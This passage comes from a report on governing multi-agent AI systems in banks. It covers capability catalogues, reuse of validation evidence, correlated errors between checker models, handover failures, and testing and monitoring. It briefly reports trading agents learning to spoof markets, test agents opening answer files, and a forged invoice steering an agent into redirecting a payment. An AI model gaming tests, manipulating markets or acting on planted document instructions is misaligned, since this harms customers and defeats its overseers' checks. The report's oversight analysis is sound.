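remaining errors = preparer's error rate × share of those errors the checker misses

If a preparer agent is wrong in 5% of cases and a checker agent misses 20% of those errors, 1% of all cases are still wrong. That rises to 4% if the checker has the same blind spots as the preparer and misses 80% of the errors. In Huyut's simulated bank, adding a second copy of the same model as a reviewer lowered the rate of rule violations by only a third.

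A better design gives the checker different evidence. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, describe an earlier system in which one agent extracted data from loan documents and another compared it across sources such as the application and the bank statements. Using two agents raised accuracy to as much as 100%. It took more computing time but was still cheaper than manual review. The improvement may have come more from the second source of evidence than from the second agent. When the figures are in fixed fields, ordinary code can make the same comparison.

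Dividing work among agents doesn't by itself separate the authority to prepare a payment from the authority to approve it. That separation requires two sets of credentials, so that whatever prepares a payment can't release it. The approver can be a person or a deterministic check, but where the law requires a person, a second agent doesn't meet that requirement.

### The capability catalogue

The main benefit, according to Szpruch and colleagues, is that banks can reuse validation evidence. They expect banks to build a rapidly growing number of agent systems from a much smaller set of parts. Validating every system from scratch would be slow and inconsistent. Validating individual tools wouldn't solve this, because the bank would have to start again whenever it changed its search supplier, for example, and because a tool's risk depends on how the bank uses it.

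They propose validating capabilities, which are modules defined by their permitted actions, constraints and required evidence. The bank lists these capabilities in a catalogue. The table shows what a catalogue entry and its supporting evidence might contain, using invented details for a capability that finds documents.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Retrieval with sources, version 3.2 |
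| Tools and scope | Read-only search of the bank's files and the public company register |
| Constraints | Approved sources only, and no accounts older than 18 months |
| Known failures | Out-of-date document, wrong company, missing citation |
| Evidence | Test results for each failure, with the required pass mark |
| Monitoring | Share of statements without a source, share of searches that find nothing |
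| Changes that require new tests | A new language model, search tool, prompt or memory |
| Current uses | Due diligence, validation reports, credit memos |

The second line of defence owns the catalogue and sets the standards of evidence. The first line owns each use and its results, proposes new capabilities, and builds and runs the tests. The second line then challenges the test results. Security and operations staff control what the tools can access and make sure the logs are complete. A lending department planning a new system can therefore learn early which parts the bank has already approved, how they tend to fail and what controls they need.

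Szpruch and colleagues warn that the second line ends up designing the systems it is supposed to challenge if its standards become too prescriptive.

Three uses illustrate the catalogue. The first is customer due diligence, which checks who a customer is and what risks the customer poses. The system summarises the documents for this check. In the second use, the system compares a model validation report with the bank's standards and supervisors' expectations. The third is the credit memo from Section 4.

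| Capability | Due diligence | Validation report | Credit memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from long documents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retrieval with sources | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical calculation | No | No | Yes |
| Drafting and release under policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the credit memo uses all four. The settings also differ between uses, so the bank may accept older documents for due diligence than for a credit memo. Leaving calculation out of the validation review seems a mistake, because validation reports contain many figures and an incorrect figure could support a false conclusion.

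A capability doesn't have to be an agent. It can span several steps of a process, and the calculation in this example is ordinary code. A bank could build the whole catalogue and run it with one agent.

The bank also has to be careful when it pools test results from different uses. Suppose the extraction module has handled 9,900 due diligence files with a 1% error rate and 100 credit files with a 10% error rate. The pooled rate is:

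(99 + 10) ÷ 10,000 = 1.09%

A lending department that relied on this figure would expect about one error in 92 files but get one in ten. Each catalogue entry should therefore report results by type of document and by use. Szpruch and colleagues allow for stricter thresholds in riskier uses, but a stricter threshold won't help if the pooled figure hides the higher error rate.

### When does a new use inherit approval?

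Under Szpruch and colleagues' rule, a new use inherits the tests, thresholds, monitoring and controls of the capabilities it reuses. The bank reassesses it if agency, authority, impact or exposure rises above what the bank approved before, or if recoverability falls. Reviewers answer four questions:

1. Does the catalogue cover every capability and the way the system combines them? If not, the new part needs a full evaluation.
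2. Which risk tier does the use belong in?
3. Does it need stronger controls than earlier uses?
4. Are the logs good enough to enforce the rules, monitor the system and investigate failures?

Suppose the bakery's bank has approved a system that drafts 300 credit memos a month for new business loans, and an underwriter approves each memo. Two other departments now want to reuse the system, one to draft annual reviews of existing loans and the other to email customers explaining why the bank refused them a loan.

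| | Annual loan reviews | Emails about refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Same steps | Higher: a customer's reply can prompt new searches |
| Authority | Same: internal memo, approved by an underwriter | Higher: sends messages outside the bank without approval |
| Impact | No higher: similar loans, and a person still decides | Higher: a false reason misleads the customer |
| Exposure | Lower: 200 memos a month from similar documents | Higher: customers can write anything |
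| Recoverability | Same: staff can correct the memo | Lower: the bank can't recall an email |
| Result | Inherits the earlier approval | Needs reassessment |

The annual reviews still have to go through the four questions, and a short test on past reviews would be sensible, but the bank needn't repeat the full validation. The emails fail even though the catalogue contains every capability they need. The evidence that the system finds the right documents is still useful, but the evidence about drafting is weaker, because earlier drafts went to underwriters who could spot a mistake and these would go to customers who can't see the file. Requiring an underwriter to approve each email would return authority to its earlier level, but exposure would still be higher.

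The rule doesn't define how large an increase has to be. If reviewers wave through five new uses, each with 20% more volume than the last, monthly volume rises from 300 to:

300 × 1.2⁵ = 746

Each step looks minor, but the last use runs at about two and a half times the volume the bank originally assessed. The bank should compare each new use with its last full evaluation, not with the most recent approval.

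Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* proposes combining inherited approval with much more automation. Specialist agents in the second line would make most risk decisions based on a written specification of each use, and escalate exceptional cases. People would still judge very high-risk uses, answer for the agents' decisions and provide independent assurance. Deloitte considers a specification good if a human reviewer can make a decision from it without asking the owner.

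This proposal comes from a consultancy and includes no measurements. An agent that reads only the specification can find a missing field or a limit that breaches policy, but it can't learn that loan officers have stopped opening the original files unless somebody has written that down. Effective challenge also requires the power to force changes, which an agent has only if the bank blocks deployment when the agent objects.

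### Does reuse save work?

Szpruch and colleagues warn that reuse reduces effort only if the bank has a stable catalogue, enforceable access limits, reliable logs and disciplined control of changes. Otherwise, the apparent saving may be "a relocation of effort rather than a reduction in it". They don't support this with figures from a bank.

Suppose a bank plans 30 uses and a full validation of each takes 40 working days:

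30 × 40 = 1,200 days

With a catalogue, it spends 50 days on each of eight capabilities, 15 days approving each use and 150 days on upkeep:

(8 × 50) + (30 × 15) + 150 = 1,000 days

If the second line keeps finding differences between uses and each approval takes 25 days, the total rises to 1,300 days and the catalogue takes more time than it saves. The lending department may still report success, because its own approvals got faster while the extra work moved to the second line and the engineers who maintain the logs. The bank therefore has to count everyone's time to know whether reuse works.

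The catalogue is easier to justify with 300 uses than with 30, because validating the capabilities costs about the same either way. A small bank with five agent systems probably doesn't need one.

### Two other frameworks

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) use "capability" to mean a kind of action that a system can take by itself, such as running code, searching the web or making a payment. Their Agentic Risk and Capability framework helps organisations find risks in a planned system. They prefer to classify actions rather than tools because many search tools create the same risks, while a single tool may allow many actions.

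The framework traces each risk to a component (such as the language model), the system's design or one of its capabilities. It then identifies how the failure happens (the agent errs, somebody manipulates it or a tool breaks) and what harm follows. The organisation scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and applies controls to those that reach its thresholds. Some controls are compulsory, some standard and some for high-risk systems.

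Khoo and colleagues work through two hypothetical systems. A research assistant has 38 possible risks, of which 10 meet the thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, leading to 17 controls. A coding agent has 48 possible risks, of which 25 are relevant. Part of the difference arises because the organisation using the coding agent is more cautious and sets the likelihood threshold at 3. A risk with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 3 would therefore count for the coding agent but not for the research assistant.

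Szpruch and colleagues build on this work, but consider scores from 1 to 5 too subjective for bank validation, where supervisors expect measured evidence. They also want controls that act during a run, while Khoo and colleagues mostly address planning. The two approaches are complementary, since a bank could use the list of risks to decide what each catalogue entry must test. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has not been empirically evaluated. They also recognise that two capabilities can together create risks that neither creates alone, such as when a system can both read web pages and make payments.

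Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, divide the oversight instead of the work. They propose four layers of control modules:

- Modules beside each model can stop it within milliseconds.
- Modules for the whole firm combine data from many models and apply its policies.
- Modules run by regulators look for patterns across firms.
- Modules run by independent auditors check the rest.

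Some modules would be simple rules and others would be agents. A lender could have one module for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and another for the EU AI Act. When either law changes, the lender could update that module without altering or redeploying its lending models. This kind of replaceability is useful even if the lender has only one agent.

Kurshan and colleagues use the example of spoofing, in which a trader places orders without intending to complete them, to mislead other traders about demand. In earlier simulations, trading software learned to spoof as a way to make a profit. Researchers reduced spoofing in one case with a detector trained to catch it, and in another by changing how the software learned. Kurshan and colleagues propose placing such detectors beside each model and adding others to detect several agents spoofing together. They explain where the detectors would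 go but don't test the layers as a system. The upper layers also require regulators to run software that receives data from many competing firms, which a bank can't arrange by itself.

### Specialist agents at Allianz and Discover

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes one of the clearest live examples, Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025. Its seven agents handle claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled during power cuts. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent watches data security, and other agents check the policy, confirm the weather, look for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises the others' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish in under five minutes, and Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time.

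Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, updated in March 2026, reports that payment time fell from about seven days to less than one. Experienced claims handlers review potential rejections, and dashboards compare the agents' outputs with outcomes. But Allianz gives no error rates and no comparison with a single agent. Automation alone could explain the faster payments. Ordinary software could check whether a storm hit the customer's address or whether the policy covers food. An employee who reads only the audit agent's summary may also miss whatever it leaves out.

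Allianz also uses a more conventional system to automate simple claims. Software extracts the text of an invoice, AI models check fields such as the date and policy number, and the system compares them with the policy and sends uncertain cases to a person. In 2025, Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically. It says it never automates payouts on the claims its seven agents handle, so it has given more autonomy to what looks like a fixed process than to the agents.

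Evidence from banks is harder to find, and Alexander and Xiao see no clear way to gauge the return on the AI that banks say they have adopted. In the most relevant experiment, Okpala and colleagues at the US card company Discover built one crew of agents to develop financial models and another to validate them. The first crew had separate agents for tasks such as preparing data, choosing a model and training it. The second checked the documentation, rebuilt the model and stress-tested it. Each crew also had a judge agent, and a human expert assigned the tasks and corrected mistakes.

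The researchers compared results on three public datasets with those from H2O AutoML, conventional software that builds models automatically. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Dataset | Agents' model | H2O AutoML | Agents' model with altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 88.9 | 82.1 | 65.0 |
| Card approval | About 99.9 | 99.9 | About 99.9 |
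| Loan default | 82.9 | 81.9 | 60.5 |

The agents built competitive models, and the stress tests revealed weaknesses that the original scores did not show. But the altered data contained randomly assigned values, so the lower scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a recession.

The card approval result should have worried the validators most. The model identified bad debts almost perfectly, yet its most important inputs included whether applicants had a work phone or a mobile phone. An experienced validator would suspect that information about the outcome had leaked into the inputs. Okpala and colleagues instead took the stable score as a sign that the model had captured the patterns well.

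The validation wasn't very independent. The same expert directed both crews, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, did much of the work in each. The researchers checked every output themselves and estimated a 1% to 10% chance that an output wouldn't match expectations. They didn't compare the crews with a single agent doing the same work, or measure whether dividing the work saved validators time or helped them find faults. The experiment shows that a crew of agents can complete these tasks under close supervision, but not that the crew is easier to govern.

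### One general agent, or software with fixed steps

Dividing the work can also reduce accuracy. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) allowed single agents and groups of agents the same amount of text for reasoning. The single agents consistently did as well or better on questions that require linking several facts. Tran and Kiela attribute many of the reported advantages of multi-agent systems to extra computing.

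Their explanation rests on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *A* be the right answer, *F* the full file and *M* a message that one agent writes after reading the file. Then:

*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *F*)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message based only on the file can't reveal more about the answer than the file does, and it may reveal less. If the first agent leaves out the email about the bakery's broken oven, later agents can't recover it from the message.

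The argument assumes that the single agent uses everything in its file perfectly. Tran and Kiela expect groups of agents to become competitive when the single agent doesn't, or when the groups get more computing. The first exception may matter to banks because loan files can run to hundreds of pages. When work is divided to keep information secret, the loss of information is intentional.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single-agent design with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and amount of computing the same. Performance depended on how well the form of coordination suited the task, and a poor match reduced it. A bank should therefore test a single agent on the bank's own cases before paying for a multi-agent system.

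It should also test ordinary software that calls a language model at fixed steps, with no agent choosing what happens next. For the bakery's loan, the software could use a model to extract figures from the accounts, calculate the ratio in code, apply the lending policy and use a model to word the letter. Each call would start with an empty memory and receive only the data for its step.

| Benefit | One agent with strict tool permissions | Software with fixed steps | Does it need several agents? |
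|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Partly, because every step shares a memory | Yes | Only if the steps can't be fixed in advance |
| Clear tests | For the tools, less so for the agent | Yes | Only for open-ended tasks |
| Separate approval | Yes, by a person or code | Yes | No |
| Locating faults | Good where tools record their results | Good | No, and more agents can make it harder |
| Replacing one part | Tools only | Any step | No |
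| Reusing evidence | Mainly for tools | Yes | No |

Fixed steps work badly when nobody can predict the next step. Someone investigating a suspicious transaction may need to trace a company's owner, then a second company, then an old payment. An agent suits that work. A separate agent should write any letters to the customer so that the investigation stays secret. An ordinary loan follows much the same path each time, so the bakery's bank should probably start with fixed software and add an agent only for cases the software can't finish, such as a large deposit that nobody can explain.

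## What can go wrong when specialist agents work together?

Suppose the bakery's bank uses three specialist agents for the loan applications that its fixed software can't finish. One reads documents, one investigates unexplained deposits and one drafts the credit memo. The bank tested each agent separately on 500 past cases before approving it. But staff prepared those cases, so the investigating agent always received correct figures. In live work it gets its figures from the document agent, along with any errors that agent makes.

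Agents can also behave differently in a group than they do alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction between language models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn their individual preferences. These effects didn't grow in proportion to the size of the group. A bank can therefore miss biases in the system its customers will use if it tests its agents one at a time, or tests three together and then runs seven.

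### Errors at handovers

The bakery's statements show a deposit of £18,000, a one-off insurance payment for its broken oven. The investigating agent confirms that the insurer sent the money and reports "deposit verified". The memo agent takes this to mean verified as income and adds it to the bakery's £30,000 of yearly earnings. The bakery would owe £25,000 a year in loan payments, and the bank requires a ratio of at least 1.25:

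correct: 30,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1.20

in the memo: 48,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1.92

The bakery now appears to qualify easily. The document agent read the right amount and the investigating agent reached the right conclusion, but the loan officer sees a wrong figure marked "verified".

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent research, lists four kinds of communication failure at handovers. In the bakery's case they might look like this:

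| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Data gap | The message gives the amount but omits that the payment was a one-off |
| Referential drift | "The account" means the current account to one agent and the savings account to the next |
| Signal corruption | £18,000 becomes £180,000 |
| Capability gap | The orchestrator asks the memo agent to check a company register it can't open |

Instructions, like data, can go wrong when one agent passes them to another. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, built a customer service system in which one agent talked to the customer and planned, a second changed the database on the first agent's orders, and a third advised on policy. The database agent carried out only 25% of 2,744 orders exactly as written. The system corrected the 13% that named a nonexistent tool and the 19% that labelled the inputs wrongly.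 Another 41% were refused or diverted.

The main cause was a design fault: the planning agent was never given the tool definitions. When Yang and Shi supplied them in a small test, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders exactly. Correcting a garbled order helps if the correction matches the planned action, but a wrong correction may lead the database agent to change the wrong record without reporting an error.

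### What studies of failed runs have found

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues classified failures in seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, across more than 200 runs, 42% of the failures were specification problems, 37% were misalignment between agents and 21% were failures to verify the work. Many of these failures therefore come from how people designed the system. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all of them.

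*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates, in which agents answered questions on subjects including finance and medicine, with 500 debates that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents kept to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates, compared with 8% of the successful ones. They also agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates, compared with 20% of the successful ones.

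In one study, increasing a team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Letting them look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required linking several facts. This is a reason for a bank to give the memo agent the bank statement itself before adding another agent to discuss the memo. But the agents in the study debated a shared question, while a bank's specialist agents usually pass work from one to the next, and a later agent may have no chance to object.

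### Permissions that no single agent holds

The three agents in the previous section had only three direct routes from a source of data to an action. If the agents can also write freely to one another, any of the four kinds of data can influence either of the two actions (changing a record and emailing a customer). That makes eight routes, five of which depend on messages between agents.

Suppose a forged invoice lists new bank details for a supplier. The document agent can't change records, but it passes the details to an agent that can. That agent updates the supplier's record, and the payment software correctly pays the account on record. The forger has redirected the payment even though every component stayed within its own permissions.

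The bank therefore has to check a request against the authority of whoever started it, as well as the permissions of the agent that carries it out. An invoice can't authorise a change of bank details, however many agents have passed the request along. Each agent also has to pass on the record of where the information came from, because otherwise the next agent would see only an instruction from a trusted agent.

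### Responsibility that no one owns

If the bakery can't repay the loan, the bank will ask who was responsible for the £18,000 error. The operations team owns the document agent, which read the amount correctly. The financial crime team owns the investigating agent, which correctly found that the deposit was genuine. The lending department owns the memo agent, which used a figure marked as verified. Each team can show that its agent met its targets, but no team was responsible for defining "verified".

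A bank can prevent this by naming one owner for the whole process, including the handovers. For each handover, the owner should record which fields pass between the agents and what each one means. Here, "sender confirmed" and "counts as regular income" would be separate fields. The owner also needs the power to block changes to an agent's output until the teams that use it agree. Otherwise, the operations team could make a change that improves its own agent's test results but causes errors in the memo.

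### How small error rates add up

Suppose a loan file goes through five steps and each step is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

0.98⁵ = 90.4%

Almost one file in ten contains an error, although every step passed its test with 98%. Now suppose a checker reviews each step and catches 80% of the errors, which the bank then corrects. The error rate per step falls to 2% × 0.2 = 0.4%, and the result is:

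0.996⁵ = 98.0%

In practice, errors are rarely independent. If all five steps tend to fail on the same badly scanned files, the errors are concentrated in fewer files, so more than 90.4% of files are entirely correct. But if the checker is also less accurate on those files, it misses more than 20% of the errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims, then:

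both wrong = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Dividing by *p* gives the share of the worker's errors that the checker misses:

*p* + *ρ* × (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to the five steps, with *p* set to 2%. The 67% figure for a second copy of the same model comes from Huyut's simulated bank.

| Checker at each step | Errors missed | Files with all five steps right |
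|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.4% |
| Second copy of the same model | 67% | 93.5% |
| Another model, *ρ* = 0.25 | 27% | 97.4% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 20% | 98.0% |
| Another model, *ρ* = 0 | 2% | 99.8% |

### How often models make the same mistakes

The correlation of 0.25 comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true. On average, a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims.

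Pairing models from different families helped little. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairs from the same family shared 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families shared 8.9%. A second way of reading the judgements gave 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. The models were often wrong individually, so many of their errors would have coincided by chance. At a 2% error rate, by the formula, correlation accounts for more than 90% of shared mistakes, so mixing families could help more with a bank's more accurate agents. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

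*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to a bank's maker-checker control, in which one model checks another's answer. Across 37 models, checkers were biased towards accepting wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and checking across families helped most. Checking also worked better for mathematics and logic than for factual knowledge, where the checker needs to know the same facts as the model that gave the answer. A bank can therefore expect a second model to be more useful for checking a repayment schedule than for checking an obscure rule of company law.

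Taking a vote among many models doesn't remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models had implied that all of them would fail together on only about 2%. A bank that judges a panel of ten models by how often two fail together may therefore underestimate how often all ten will.

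Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "revenue rose" and "revenue did not rise". If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. The method misses shared errors when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because neither model contradicts itself.

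### What the scaling study measured

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, first posted in December 2025, describes four kinds of agent team. Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. Decentralised agents debate with one another, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator as well as some direct discussion between agents.

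The latest version covers six benchmarks. The table shows one agent's average success rate and the relative change with two kinds of team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
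| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

The financial benchmark has 50 questions that an entry-level analyst might answer. Agents could search company filings, news and operating data at the same time, and the orchestrator combined what they found. The centralised team's success rate was only 63.1%, so the 81% gain doesn't mean it was ready to work unsupervised. In Minecraft, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. Teams invented separate jobs for looking up a recipe and checking the inventory, and used their limited computing on messages.

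The study also reports "error amplification" of 17.2 times for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the text of the agents' run logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many more tasks failed. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks on average, 1.18 times the single-agent rate of 53.4%, so a bank that uses them shouldn't expect 17 times as many bad loans.

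A single agent's success rate was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Above about 45%, extra agents usually made results worse or added little. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes this as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15 of 16 configurations on the software and command-line tasks. Few banks would give real work to an agent that fails more than half the time, so most agents good enough to deploy are already above the threshold.

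### Later tests

The main experiments used models from 2025, such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers later tested GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, but only on web research. The best team beat the single agent with all three, by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each Gemini model. But the best team was never a hybrid, although the study's formula had predicted that hybrid teams would do best.

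Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in October 2026, in about 7,950 simulated conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their centralised team scored on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent. In the two combinations of model and company where the rule clearly predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Using the team made no measurable difference to the number of wrongful database changes, the error a bank would most want a second agent to prevent.

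Part of this loss comes from the garbled orders described above, and a better-built team might do well. Part also comes from the limit on computing, but even without it the team at best matched a single agent, and it used 5.5 times as much text. Most of the models were small, so the result is weak evidence about teams of the strongest models available in late 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two models did worse together than one alone.

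### The claims about trading teams

Developers of trading systems report much larger gains from teams of agents, with cumulative returns between 23% and more than 400%. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) reviewed 12 such systems in March and compared them with two single agents. These self-reported figures measure trading returns, not whether a team follows the law or treats customers fairly.

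Nguyen and Pham set five conditions for a credible test:

- The model hasn't seen the test period's prices in training.
- The list of shares includes companies that later failed.
- The results cover several separate periods.
- The returns are net of trading costs.
- The test includes both rising and falling markets.

None of the systems that published trading results met more than two. Trading costs alone can reverse a result. A system that trades every day and pays 0.1% to 0.2% each time loses 25 to 50 percentage points of return a year. FinMem, a single-agent system, reported a 23% gain on Microsoft shares, which became a 22% loss when other researchers included costs and changed the test period slightly.

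In their review, Nguyen and Pham suggest that how agents coordinate matters more than which model they use. In two of the systems, removing the coordination cut returns relative to risk by 15% to 30%, while using a smaller model changed them by only 5% to 8%. Their claim is still a hypothesis because nobody has run the controlled experiment needed to confirm it.

They also give a simple test of whether discussion pays for itself. If it improves the prices at which a system buys and sells by a total of *Δp*, and the gap between buying and selling prices is *s*, the bank should use a team only when:

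*s* < *Δp* ÷ 2

If discussion gains 0.06%, the gap has to be below 0.03%, which limits teams to heavily traded shares. Discussion also takes time, and during two rounds of debate the price can move against the trader by 0.05% to 0.2%, which could wipe out the gain.

### Which work to divide, and where to check it

Research on a large company's filings, news and competitors suits several agents, because each search can proceed without the others and the results come with sources. A single agent suits a conversation with a customer, or any task in which each step depends on the last. The bakery's loan is mostly this kind of work. The need to keep information secret can still be a reason to divide the work among agents.

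If a bank uses several agents, a central validation step can catch some of their errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, agents failed to use information they already had in 8.3% of cases with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% when working alone. But the centralised teams needed 27.7 turns per task, while a single agent needed 7.2, and they succeeded about a third as often for the same amount of text. The orchestrator, which handles every file, can also make mistakes.

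The bank has to choose between checking each step and checking only the finished file. With five steps that are each right 98% of the time, 9.6% of files contain an error. A single final check that catches 80% of those files leaves 1.9% wrong, about the same as five separate checks. It also causes fewer false alarms. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of correct work, one check stops 5% of good files, while five stop:

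1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

The case for checking each step therefore depends on whether errors are easier to see there than in the finished memo. The bakery's ratio of 1.92 looks normal in the memo. If a final check catches only 40% of such errors, 5.8% of files remain wrong. But before the memo agent uses the £18,000, ordinary code can require a separate field stating whether it is regular income, and stop the file if that field is empty.

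## How are agent systems tested, monitored and stopped?

Even if the bakery's bank checks every handover between its loan agents, it may not know how often the whole system fails. It therefore has to test the whole system before launch, and keep monitoring it afterwards because some failures are too rare to appear in any test the bank could realistically run.

### Four kinds of test

| Test | How it works | What it can miss |
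|---|---|---|
| Module test | Staff give one module inputs with known answers | Errors that arise between modules |
| Whole-process test | The full system handles invented cases with simulated tools, including malicious documents and broken tools | Problems that nobody thought to invent |
| Replay | The system handles past cases | New products, customers and frauds |
| Shadow running | The system handles live cases beside staff, but its output has no effect | How customers and staff respond to it |

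A test of the whole process should cover the controls as well as the agents. Szpruch and colleagues want testers to attempt forbidden steps, such as releasing an unapproved credit memo. They also want security staff to confirm that no tool can act without passing through the gate.

Testers should judge an agent by the bank's records rather than by its closing message. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks, including car insurance claims and staff requests at an online bank. Software compared the final database with the correct one and failed any run with a wrong, missing or extra change. In many failed runs, the agent changed some records and finished without an error, so a tester looking for error messages would have passed them.

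Replaying past decisions to test an agent can leak the answers to it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that an audit of one of its tests found that agents could open a file containing the answers or look them up on websites that had copied the test. Similarly, if a bank replays a café's 2024 loan application and lets the agent search the web, the agent may find a 2025 article about the café closing. The bank therefore has to limit every source to what existed on the day of the original decision. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so for those cases a replay shows only whether the agent agrees with the staff.

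Shadow running avoids the leak because nobody knows the outcome yet. But the agent can't write to customers during the test, so the bank won't find out how well it asks for a missing tax return.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the bank wants evidence that its system makes a wrong loan offer less than once in 1,000 cases. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

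(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

A bank that drafts 300 credit memos a month would need ten months of shadow running to collect 3,000 cases. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the bank would then need about 4,700 cases with no second failure.

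Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that agents acting alone in high-stakes work need to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the unpredictability of their remaining errors stops mattering. Showing the higher figure would take 300,000 checked cases, which few banks could collect. A hard limit, such as a gate that can't pay out more than €50, protects a bank against rare and serious failures better than a longer test does.

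The formula also assumes that one case says nothing about the next, which is seldom true. If the 3,000 files come from 300 accountants, with ten files each, an agent that understands one accountant's layout will probably read all ten correctly. A common correction for groups of *m* cases with correlation *ρ* is:

effective cases = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 3,000 files count as about 545 independent files, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.55%. The bank can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, so it has to assume a value. Running 100 files 30 times each doesn't help either, because the 3,000 runs still cover only 100 files.

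Unrelated test files can also give misleading results if they differ from live work. Suppose 5% of live applications contain handwritten accounts but none of the test files do, and the agent fails on 10% of the applications with handwritten accounts. Those failures alone would affect 0.5% of live applications, five times the bank's target.

A test's answer key also needs checking. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks in a simulated airline test because other researchers had found errors in them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) audited 251 groups of simple questions and discarded 115 for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer. A bank will probably find similar faults in its own test cases, since past loan decisions include mistakes.

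### What reliability tests have found

An agent that succeeds on 90% of cases may fail on the same 10% every time or on a different 10% each day. Staff can plan to take over the failing cases only if they know which ones those will be. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy. They gave 15 models 165 research tasks and the remaining 26 airline tasks, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail in about 20% of calls. The table shows the range of scores on Princeton's tracker, where 1 is the best.

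| Measure | What it covers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar results, steps and costs on every run | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | Success despite broken tools, new formats or reworded requests | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches the results | 0.43–0.84 |
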